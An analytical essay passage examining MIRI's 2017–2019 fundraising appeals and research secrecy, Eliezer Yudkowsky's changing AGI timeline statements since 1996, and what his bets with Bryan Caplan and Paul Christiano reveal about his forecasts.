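MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million to help cover a projected 2020 budget of $6.8 million and keep 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves. It planned to add around ten research staff by the end of 2021. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported recent hires and promoted both the fundraiser and a Facebook matching offer.

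The appeal gives no date or timeline for AGI and doesn't say that time was short. MIRI wrote that humanity was missing some of the core concepts that AGI developers would need to align their systems "down the road", a phrase that suggests no rush. It also said that donations encouraged it to move faster in hiring. For its broader thinking, MIRI referred readers to Soares's post from the year before, which it said "continues to be a great overview of where MIRI stands today".

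By endorsing the post this way, MIRI was in effect still telling donors who followed the link in 2019 that haste was essential. The drive raised $601,120, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), well short of the goal.

### Did the links carry the message?

There is a reasonable case that they did, because a charity doesn't have to repeat all its views in every appeal, and MIRI's donors may well have read the strategy posts when they came out. The donors were a small group, with 358 contributing to the 2017 fundraiser and 345 to the next one, and many of them knew the organization well. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported that the number of new donors had fallen by 27% while the number of returning donors had kept growing. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had quoted Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay to subscribers six weeks before that year's appeal, and MIRI's *November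 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced Soares's post and the fundraiser together.

However, MIRI gave readers little idea of what the links led to. The 2018 appeal described Soares's post as covering MIRI's new research directions, how they related to its older work, and why it was keeping results private. The newsletter's description added that more people should come and work at MIRI than readers might think. Neither description mentioned haste, so a donor relying on them would have expected a discussion of research methods and publication policy, and might have skipped it.

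Donors who did follow the links would still have learned little about dates. The only figure they would have found was MIRI's example year of 2035, with a probability that could have been anywhere from about 50% to 80%. In 2018 they would have learned that the staff were worried and disagreed with one another. This was honest, but it would not have helped a donor decide whether AGI was likely to arrive before a donation made in, say, 2025 could do any good.

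The links therefore show that MIRI did not hide its change of view from donors. They do not show that MIRI used the change to ask for money, and MIRI based its fundraising targets on budgets and reserves, which suggests that it did not. But the change did contribute to the appeal indirectly. In December 2017, MIRI said that it was starting new research because its strategic picture had changed, and that it wanted a bigger team and more money because of the new research. Shorter timelines were thus part of the reason for the expansion that donors were paying for, and MIRI should have told them so in the appeal itself, if only in a sentence.

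During the 2019 fundraiser, someone outside MIRI questioned whether its public statements matched what its leaders thought. On 20 December the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and helped MIRI with recruiting, held a question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019). A commenter called Riceissa had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had very short timelines and were confident of them, and asked whether this was true. Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, replied with passages from Soares's 2018 post and from Yudkowsky. He thought MIRI's staff had said openly in many places that short timelines were influencing what they did. Riceissa had already read those passages and answered that they "don't sound like the private information" behind the question.

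This evidence is thin because it is second-hand, and other commenters disputed an anonymous post that made similar claims. But Pace himself had a related concern. He said that in his experience many well-informed people, including some at MIRI, explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines. He compared the result to a herd running from a jaguar that only the leaders have seen. Following them may be sensible, but the rest of the herd can't check whether the jaguar is there. Someone who gave to MIRI because people close to it seemed frightened would have been in a similar position.

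### What secrecy meant for donors

Soares's 2018 post also announced that MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. This extended the limited privacy of 2017 to most of MIRI's research.

The first reason he listed for the policy was that MIRI was in a hurry. He thought researchers would reach important insights sooner if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. Another reason was that a better understanding of intelligence might help people build AGI as well as align it, and it was hard to tell in advance which ideas would help people build it. Researchers worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and reported thinking more freely in closed retreats where they knew their ideas would stay private.

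The need for speed is a stronger reason for secrecy if AGI is near, while the risk of helping others build AGI is a stronger reason if it is far away, because MIRI's ideas would then have time to influence the field. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's work was less likely to affect how people built it. But since his colleagues disagreed about timelines, he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence that MIRI's leaders privately expected AGI soon, because part of the case for it was that AGI might be far away.

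Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, collaborate with them and get useful criticism. Raising money would also be harder, because prospective donors would find it harder to know "whether our work is worth supporting". These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and he thought it was workable now partly because money was less of a constraint. On LessWrong, Pace found the decision sensible for a group focused entirely on research. A commenter planning a dissertation on related problems thought the policy might be beneficial but feared spending years duplicating results that MIRI already had.

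For donors, one practical loss was a scorecard. MIRI had been publishing predictions of its progress in each area of its mathematical research and then grading the results, on a scale from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress. The researcher Scott Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018 and graded the public results afterwards:

| Research area | Predicted | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
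| How an AI models a world that it is part of | 3 | 1 |
| Delegating safely to another system | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping a system's parts from pursuing goals of their own | 2 | 2 |
| Other work | 2 | 2 |

Results fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three of the five areas. But MIRI explained that it had kept more of its research private than he had expected, and that the grades were not meant to represent its overall progress. It then stopped making predictions because it could not tell how much of its 2019 work it would disclose. These are sensible reasons, but they also show how little donors could now learn from the published record, since MIRI would have published little whether it was making great progress in private or none.

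Outside reviewers faced the same difficulty. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a donor reviewed a large amount of AI safety research from 2017 before deciding where to give, which works only for published research. MIRI might have arranged for a trusted outsider to read the private work and report on its quality, but it mentioned no such arrangement in the 2018 or 2019 appeals. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) said it saw itself as asking only one of two kinds of donors for money, because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one.

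MIRI still told donors how many people it had hired and how much it was spending, and it continued to publish some research, including a well-received 2019 paper on how AI systems might develop goals their makers did not intend. Donors could see that MIRI was growing quickly, but not whether the growth was bringing it closer to solving alignment, which was the reason it was hurrying to grow.

In the 2019 appeal, Soares reported that progress on the new research had been "slower than expected", and that he was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions. He also said he felt steadily less confused each week and expected more exciting results "reasonably soon". He was candid in admitting disappointment while asking for $1 million, and a donor might trust him more for it. But donors had to take his word for the research's prospects, because only people inside MIRI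 could judge whether his optimism was justified. MIRI gave up on the programme in 2020.

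## Why does Yudkowsky decline to name a year, and what has he said instead?

In its December 2017 appeal, MIRI referred donors to Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay, in which he urges people to act early but doesn't say when AGI will arrive. Between 1996 and 2002, however, he had named a series of years for the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, and all of those years have now passed.

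### The years he named, 1996 to 2002

Yudkowsky calculated his first date in *Staring into the Singularity*, which he wrote as a teenager. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two years, and that once AI systems do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time. A human-level AI system would therefore double its speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, and so on, with the intervals adding up to four years. Using figures for the computers of the day and for the human brain, he got 2021 as the end of this series, according to a passage that a blogger copied out in *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He added that he would like to do it sooner. On this model, human-level AI would have arrived in about 2017. AI Impacts's *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* dates the essay to 1996 and classes the calculation as an extrapolation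 from hardware.

By 1999, Yudkowsky had a plan to make AI arrive sooner. In September, he told a mailing list for futurists that AI researchers would take until 2020 "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. In October, he posted a playful "hoped-for timeline", *The next 100 months*, in which the Singularity Institute, an organization that did not yet exist, announces in July 2007 that it is testing an AI.

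In *The Plan to Singularity*, released on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 for creating AI and said 2005 would be better. His announcement of the plan said the 2010 target assumed that work started soon. He called the target "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom). He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. This resembles the lead-time claims MIRI later made to donors, except that in 2000 he saw AI as the remedy for the danger of nanotechnology.

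In a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He thought he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005 "if someone handed me a hundred million dollars a year", and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would provide the money. No MIRI appeal from 2015 to 2019 connected a date to money so directly.

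By then he was also making forecasts. In January 2001, a member of the mailing list remarked that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky said that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". He gave four reasons for the change:

- He had worked out how to build the AI himself, on a cluster of ordinary computers.
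- Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them to do what a fast chip can do one step at a time. He had therefore cut his estimate of the computing power required by "three or four orders of magnitude".
- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, and now asked how soon he had to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

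The point about neurons alone could have moved the date that far. If computing speed doubles every two years, needing a thousandth as much of it brings the date forward by about 20 years, and needing a ten-thousandth as much by about 27. The last reason concerns what the date is used for, rather than evidence about AI. A person deciding whether to rely on a pension wants to know the latest plausible date, while a person with things to finish wants to know the earliest, so Yudkowsky's date could have moved without his learning anything new.

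A year later, in *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he put the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". He explained some years afterwards that he had started with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outward until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall outside them. This added only three years at the start and five at the end.

Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from that period. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. Elsewhere on the site he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Only the second statement covers the range he gave in January 2002.

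### What he thought when he gave no date

After John Baez's 2011 interview, Yudkowsky explained that he had not answered the question about timescales because he had "no logical way of knowing" and was reluctant to make up an answer. He thought it much harder to say when an intelligence explosion would happen than whether it would.

One commenter who defended Yudkowsky recalled that he spent about half of his planning effort on scenarios in which the Singularity came before 2040 and half on later ones, but put a question mark after the year. Even if the memory is right, an even split of effort doesn't necessarily mean he thought the two were equally likely. He may have thought, as Jessica Taylor did in 2016, that early scenarios deserved extra effort. If he gave them twice as much effort for each percentage point of probability, an even split would mean he saw only a one-in-three chance of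 the Singularity before 2040.

Better evidence comes from 2013, when Carl Shulman, a research colleague, wrote on LessWrong that his median for roughly human-level AI was near the end of the century. The exact figure was 2083. Yudkowsky called this "enormously optimistic" and said Shulman was the first halfway-sane person he had heard put the median so late. He said that if AGI arrived in 2120 without any great catastrophe beforehand, he would have to conclude, among other things, that improvements in computer chips had almost stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013, that machine learning had reached a plateau, and that the world economy had slowed.

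Yudkowsky must have had a view about dates, or he would not have needed to change his mind about so much. That view also affected his plans. He said that if he shared Shulman's median, he would spend almost all his current time and funding on launching CFAR, the rationality nonprofit, and would write about AI mostly for his successors. Two years later, MIRI told donors that smarter-than-human AI "may be 50 years or more away". Yudkowsky could have agreed that this was possible, but his answer to Shulman suggests that he expected such AI sooner.

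### His reasons for refusing

In the fire-alarm essay, Yudkowsky bases his argument about dates on how badly experts judge what is near. At a conference, he heard prominent AI researchers say confidently that AGI was decades away. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasting two years ahead is hard and forecasting ten years ahead is "laughably hard". He argued that since experts don't know what will still be impossible in ten years, their inability to see how to build AGI is poor evidence that it is far off.

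One LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to the panel, since even somebody with a perfect model of AI's future would need time to search it for the least impressive impossible thing, so a pause shows little. The objection is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the anecdote, because there are historical cases too. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he noted that people said aircraft and nuclear weapons were 50 years away when they were two years away. Others had said, decades too early, that they were coming soon.

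The examples of people who predicted a technology too early matter as much as the others, because if nobody can time a new technology, nobody can say confidently that AGI is near, either. In the fire-alarm essay, Yudkowsky concentrates on people who think AGI is far away, though his own forecasts of 2001 and 2002 are examples of the opposite mistake.

He made a more detailed case in the 2021 essay, which criticized a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparing it with the brain and with evolution. She gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors*.

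Yudkowsky wrote much of the essay as a dialogue, and one of the people he argues with is an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 the real Moravec had predicted strong AI by about 2010, because he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power by then. He got the supercomputers right to within about two years, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date of AGI depends on three things:

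- how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph and extend;
- how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

A forecaster must know all of these to know the date, however good the graph is. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke law he invented, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if aliens confirmed that the law was exactly true, people would know that the danger was growing but not when it would become urgent, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is now.

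Yudkowsky's own history supports this argument better than Moravec's does. In 2001 he said that a computer running at 200 hertz would need massive parallel power to run a spreadsheet, and that the brain was in the same position. He used this to bring his forecast of the Singularity forward. In the 2021 essay he uses the spreadsheet example again, now with a 100-hertz computer, and again argues that AGI could need less computing power than the brain. He still accepted the argument after 20 years, but he no longer believed he could use it to predict when AGI would arrive. A single argument about the computing power required had once moved his forecast by two decades, so he had good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on it.

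Yudkowsky had two further reasons for not giving even a rough range of his own. He worried that if he put his intuitions about timing into numbers, the numbers would be worse than the intuitions and he would start relying on them. He also thought that talking about timelines was bad for people's mental health, and that others might cope with it less well than he did. If he is right about the second, he should keep quiet even about a forecast he trusts.

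He then conceded that his outward behaviour "seems to reveal a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". Although he hedged it twice, this is a forecast that AGI has at least an even chance of arriving before 2050. His median is earlier than Cotra's, which is 2052, but the gap could be seven years (if his is 2045) or 22 (if it is 2030), depending on what he meant by "well before".

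The concession is in tension with his refusal to name a year. In the same essay, Yudkowsky advises people who cannot find a model that makes narrow predictions to put a "numerical distribution" on their uncertainty, and to remember that it describes their own ignorance. He had said much the same in his 2006 post about apples on a tree. On AGI, however, he gave readers only one point on the distribution.

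### What he has said since

His public statements became more specific after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. On 2 December he wrote on Twitter that he guessed scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to produce AGI, and that it would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten. That child would start kindergarten in about September 2028 or 2029, so he evidently considered six or seven years surprisingly long.

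In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems in an essay in *Time* magazine. He described the grief of people working on the problem who saw a young daughter lose her first tooth and expected her never to reach adulthood. A child who is six in 2023 turns 18 in 2035. But he was describing what people feared, and he gave no probability.

In February 2024, Yudkowsky gave Tom Lamont of the *Guardian* a range. He said that if he were forced to put probabilities on it, humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". He added, "Could be two years, could be 10," which means 2026 to 2034. This was an estimate of how long humanity had left, which in his view is slightly longer than the time until AGI.

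The table shows how much time each of his main statements left.

| When he said it | What he said | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | 25 years |
| January 2001 | Around 2008, possibly as late as 2020 | 7 to 19 years |
| January 2002 | Probably 2008 to 2015 | 6 to 13 years |
| About 2011 | Half of planning effort on dates before 2040 (a commenter's recollection) | About 29 years, if effort matched probability |
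| December 2021 | Median "well before 2050" | Well under 28 years |
| February 2024 | "Could be two years, could be 10" | 2 to 10 years |

Yudkowsky's estimates of how far away AGI is have both lengthened and shortened, contrary to the common suspicion that AI forecasts always put it the same distance away. His horizon was short when he was setting up the institute and expected to build the AI himself, much longer ten years later, and shorter again as AI improved. Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Cotra has since moved her median to about 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone substantially weaker than the one in her report. The difference between her and Yudkowsky now looks smaller than it did in 2021, mostly because her forecast changed.

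### Garfinkel's critique

The fullest criticism of Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published in June 2022. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the risk for a long time, though he did not dispute that Yudkowsky was worth reading.

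Two of Garfinkel's six examples are about dates. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel saw a resemblance to Yudkowsky's present view, because in both cases he was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon cause a catastrophe.

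Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky had written at length about his early mistakes, but mostly about why he took so long to see that AI would be dangerous. On this reading, when Yudkowsky disowned his early work, he admitted that he had been wrong about alignment but said little about having been wrong about dates.

Another of Garfinkel's examples is less directly relevant to the refusal. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with modest computers to find a few deep insights and produce an AI that rapidly improved itself. If AGI arrives that way, its date is almost impossible to forecast, because nobody can predict when the insights will come. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel thought the following decade fit Hanson's view better, since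 huge amounts of computing power and data had clearly been central to progress. Companies plan and pay for computing power years ahead, so the more AGI depends on it, the more informative a forecast like Cotra's is, and the weaker Yudkowsky's case against such forecasts. He can still reply that nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires.

Garfinkel stated most of the critique's limits himself. He called his examples cherry-picked, said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, and gave about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something. Some readers thought it unfair to use the early forecasts at all. One compared them to a high-school essay, and said that critics could use them only because Yudkowsky had been virtuous enough to write his views down. Garfinkel rejected the comparison in his reflections on the discussion, arguing that few people that age decide that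 a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organization in response and devote years of their lives to it. This seems right, and one of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded the main point, writing that the mistake about nanotechnology was obviously some evidence that Yudkowsky's technology timelines are too aggressive in general.

Garfinkel conceded that he had not really shown how to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight, which was the post's main claim. He still held that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

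The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the most substantial reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said that people who break new ground always have mixed records, and that most critics look better only because they have made no big claims. He thought the point of deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter less, since a funder's decision about a grant would rarely change if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed, saying that people who must decide now, for example whether to move biosecurity money to AI, need the numbers, and that his own often differed from Yudkowsky's by far more than a factor of two.

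Ngo has the stronger case on dates. One of Shah's examples was about the chance of doom, where 50% and 99.99% lead to very different priorities. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive tend to be closer together. If Yudkowsky gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving within fifteen years and a donor halved that, the remaining 30% would still be plenty of reason to care about alignment.

### Does vagueness protect him from being wrong?

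Critics' second complaint, almost the reverse of Garfinkel's, is that since his early forecasts failed, Yudkowsky has avoided saying anything definite enough to be proved wrong. In a later argument about Cotra's report, one critic told him that he had never made concrete predictions in public, which made it worse for him to attack people who had. The critic overlooked everything Yudkowsky wrote before 2003, but fairly described most of what he has written since.

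The critic also estimated how much the outcome could favor one forecast over another. Cotra had given AGI about a 15% chance of arriving before 2036, and forecasters with shorter timelines might have said 40%. A forecast gains one bit over another if it gave twice the probability to what actually happened. If AGI arrives before 2036, the 40% forecast gains log₂(40/15), or about 1.4 bits, over Cotra's. If it doesn't, Cotra's forecast gains log₂(85/60), or about 0.5 bits. Neither result would prove much, and Yudkowsky can't take credit for the larger gain because he never gave the 40% forecast.

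By the same measure, "well before 2050" is an almost riskless forecast. If there is no AGI by 2050, he will have given a probability of perhaps 50% or 60% to something that didn't happen, which is about as embarrassing as losing a coin toss. His 2002 range, which turned out to be wrong, was much riskier. He never attached a percentage to it, but suppose he left 5% for dates after 2020. Someone who gave those dates 80% would have beaten him by four bits. The later statement cannot fail so badly, but if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, readers will still be able to say he was right to put his median earlier than Cotra's, even without knowing how much earlier it was.

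Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the economy more gradually, pressed Yudkowsky on the same problem in September 2021. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky treated past events such as AlphaGo's success as evidence for his view but did not seem to have "any short-term predictions about AI being different". He wanted a prediction they could check before the end of the world. Yudkowsky answered that his story looks like business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, so for the next few years they would both mostly extrapolate the same trends. His position is consistent, and it may be unavoidable if he is right about how AGI will arrive, but it means that ordinary progress can't count in favour of his view. The two did eventually agree on a bet about AI and a mathematics competition.

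Yudkowsky answers the charge of vagueness by saying that precise dates mislead people, including the person who gives them. Once a year is in print, people repeat it and drop the uncertainty. For example, the writer Kevin Kelly once compiled a list of predicted dates for the Singularity and put Yudkowsky down for 2005, the earliest year in his range, which ran to 2020. Kelly also listed Nick Bostrom as predicting 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond.

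People have inferred a year for AGI from Yudkowsky's statements even though he declines to give one. In the argument over Cotra's report, one reader combined Yudkowsky's remarks about 2050, kindergarten and children growing up with his trades on a prediction market, and estimated a median of 2029 with very wide uncertainty on both sides. The reader admitted that this was only an estimate from outward behaviour. Yudkowsky had never said 2029, and a different reader could have used the same remarks to justify 2033.

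He could have avoided both problems by giving a wide interval, as Soares did in 2015. Nobody could mistake "5 to 80 years" for a prediction of a particular year, and that interval will be wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by 2095. A similar interval from Yudkowsky would have shown MIRI's donors how far its best-known thinker agreed with the people asking them for money.

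## What do Yudkowsky's public bets say about his timelines?

Yudkowsky declines to state a timeline for AGI, but he wrote in 2006 that people who are willing to bet on something have given it a probability, whether they admit it or not. Since then, he has bet money on AI at least three times and once set his own forecast against another researcher's. None of these four was about when AGI will arrive, and the one that comes closest started as a joke.

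### How a bet reveals a probability

Suppose someone risks $20 to win $80 if it snows on New Year's Day. The bet makes money on average only if the chance of snow is above 20%, because 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.2. Anyone who takes it to make money must therefore think the chance is above 20%. The bet doesn't show how far above, since someone certain of snow would take it too.

Even this minimum is reliable only if the bettor cares about the money, has no other reason to bet, and expects to be able to collect and spend the winnings. An ordinary bet on the end of the world fails the last condition, because someone who bets that the world will end can't collect or spend the winnings if they are right.

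### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got around this problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan, who thought Yudkowsky's fears were fanciful, sent him $100 to use in the meantime. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published on his blog, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI ends the world before 1 January 2030.

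The two men defined the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, however badly they are doing. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI under their control to end the world in the way they wanted, but not if somebody just builds an AGI and releases it. Yudkowsky wins only if AGI arrives in time and kills everyone.

The bet works like a 13-year loan. If the world survives, Yudkowsky pays back twice what he received, which is about 5.5% a year on top of inflation, since 1.055^13 ≈ 2. Let p be the chance that AI ends the world in time, and r the yearly rate at which he discounts later money for ordinary reasons, after inflation. He breaks even when the $100, grown at that rate, equals what he expects to repay:

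100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 ÷ 2

| Real interest rate (r) | Chance of doom needed to break even (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

How much the bet reveals about Yudkowsky's timelines depends on the real interest rate. At a rate of zero, he needs to think extinction by 2030 is as likely as not, while at 5.5% he could take the money without expecting extinction at all. Caplan saw the bet as mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, though he thought even rates that high were far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

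If Yudkowsky took the bet to make money and 3% is the right rate, he gave extinction by AI at least a 27% chance before 2030, and AGI at least the same chance of arriving by then. His timelines would then have been shorter than the more cautious readings of MIRI's April 2017 update suggest, since under those readings AGI had only a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. Even then, the bet wouldn't be enough to work out his median date for extinction. If the risk was the same every year, 27% in 13 years implies a median of about 2046, but he could have put most of the remaining 73% in the 2030s or in the next century.

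### Why he made it

Yudkowsky explained his motives in a comment under Caplan's post. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect record in public bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability". The terms required Caplan to mention, when he announced the bet, that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to end.

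Yudkowsky added that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", and the small stakes are consistent with that. At a 3% rate, $200 in 2030 was worth about $136 in 2017, so a person who thought doom impossible would have lost about $36 by taking his side. Many people would pay that much for the humor and publicity. One reader of Caplan's post complained that such a small bet was not a costly signal of sincerity.

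Yudkowsky did allow readers one inference. When he humorously imagined what to ask of Caplan's luck, his intuition was that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. This is better evidence of his timeline than the odds are, because the date came to mind when he wasn't trying to make a forecast. It suggests that in early 2017 the 2030s already felt dangerous to him. But it is only a remark about an intuition, and he has said that his intuitions about timing get worse when he turns them into numbers.

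Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to pay back his mortgage either if the world ended. If a bank would have lent Yudkowsky $100 at 3% above inflation, he would have done better to borrow from the bank, whatever he thought of the chance of doom. The break-even figures therefore apply only to someone choosing between Caplan's money and no loan. Sumner accepted that the bet made sense as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record.

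In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) made a similar argument against people who expect AI to kill everyone. He had never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is too quick, because someone who gives doom a 30% chance has, by their own estimate, a 70% chance of having to repay the money. They may also care more about preventing the disaster than about having fun before it.

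The post also announced a second bet, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The bet runs for less than four years, so Colburn is paying at least 19% a year in real terms. At a 3% interest rate, he needs about a 44% chance of doom to break even. Unless he too had other motives, his bet therefore reveals much more about his beliefs than Yudkowsky's did about his own.

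### AlphaGo and the $10 bet

One of the bets Yudkowsky lost in 2016 was that AlphaGo would not win its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. He didn't mention the odds in his comment on Caplan's blog, so the bet can't be turned into a probability. In Garfinkel's examples of bad dates, Yudkowsky expected a technology too early, but here he bet money on AI progressing more slowly than it did. The following spring, MIRI gave AlphaGo as one of its reasons for shortening its timelines.

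Yudkowsky said he had bet alongside the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, a group with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a later discussion, one reader doubted that he had remembered their forecast correctly. If they had favoured AlphaGo, he would look worse by comparison, but he would have underestimated AlphaGo either way.

His earliest known bet on AI dates from 2008. A reader predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without attending to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term then for what people now call alignment, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. A commenter on Caplan's post confirmed paying him the $10.

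Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead by his own estimate if he thinks his chance of ever having to pay is below 1%. With 3% real interest and a 30-year wait, that limit rises to about 2.4%, because $10 grows to about $24. He was evidently confident that the world would not survive such an AI. But he gave no deadline, so he could have made the same bet whether he expected superintelligence in 2015 or in 2100. The terms were also vague in other ways. A reader asked whether any attention to safety at all would count, and the person who had paid the $10 thought a week was long enough to see whether the world had survived.

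### The Olympiad forecasts

The fourth case involved probabilities but no money. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were looking for a disagreement that would be settled before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of headlines about AI proving theorems in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano said that a gold in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level".

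A reader then pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave the event about an 8% chance by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano started at less than 4% for the end of 2025, but moved to 8% for a gold medal and 4% for the single hardest problem after he looked through ten past contests and found them easier for a machine than he had remembered. In February 2022, Christiano (2022) recorded both men's forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and proposed a way to score them.

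Christiano counted the score in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. The amounts differ because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so observers would have learned little from its absence about who was the better forecaster.

Christiano first suggested that if Yudkowsky won their bet, an observer who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A reader thought this was far too strong and proposed a factor closer to 1.05, since neither bettor had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote.

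Yudkowsky could have scored higher by accepting Christiano's invitation to state a higher probability in advance. A forecast of 30% would have earned him about 1.9 bits if the event happened. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

### What counted as "by the end of 2025"?

Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had written of an AI built before the International Math Olympiad, which took place in July that year. An AI that first reached gold level in November would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. The difference mattered to traders on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which depended on either man acknowledging that an AI had succeeded. Some traders thought a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems if it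 had never seen them, but Christiano told them he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and he hoped they would write it up.

Before the contest, Christiano listed his conditions on the market's page. The AI had to reach the gold threshold by solving enough problems completely, with no partial credit, within the students' time limit. Its makers had to choose the software and settings beforehand, and they could not run a hundred attempts and report the best. Christiano would have put the probability at about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Yudkowsky would then have gained about 0.7 bits, so the disputed wording changed his gain by about a third of a bit.

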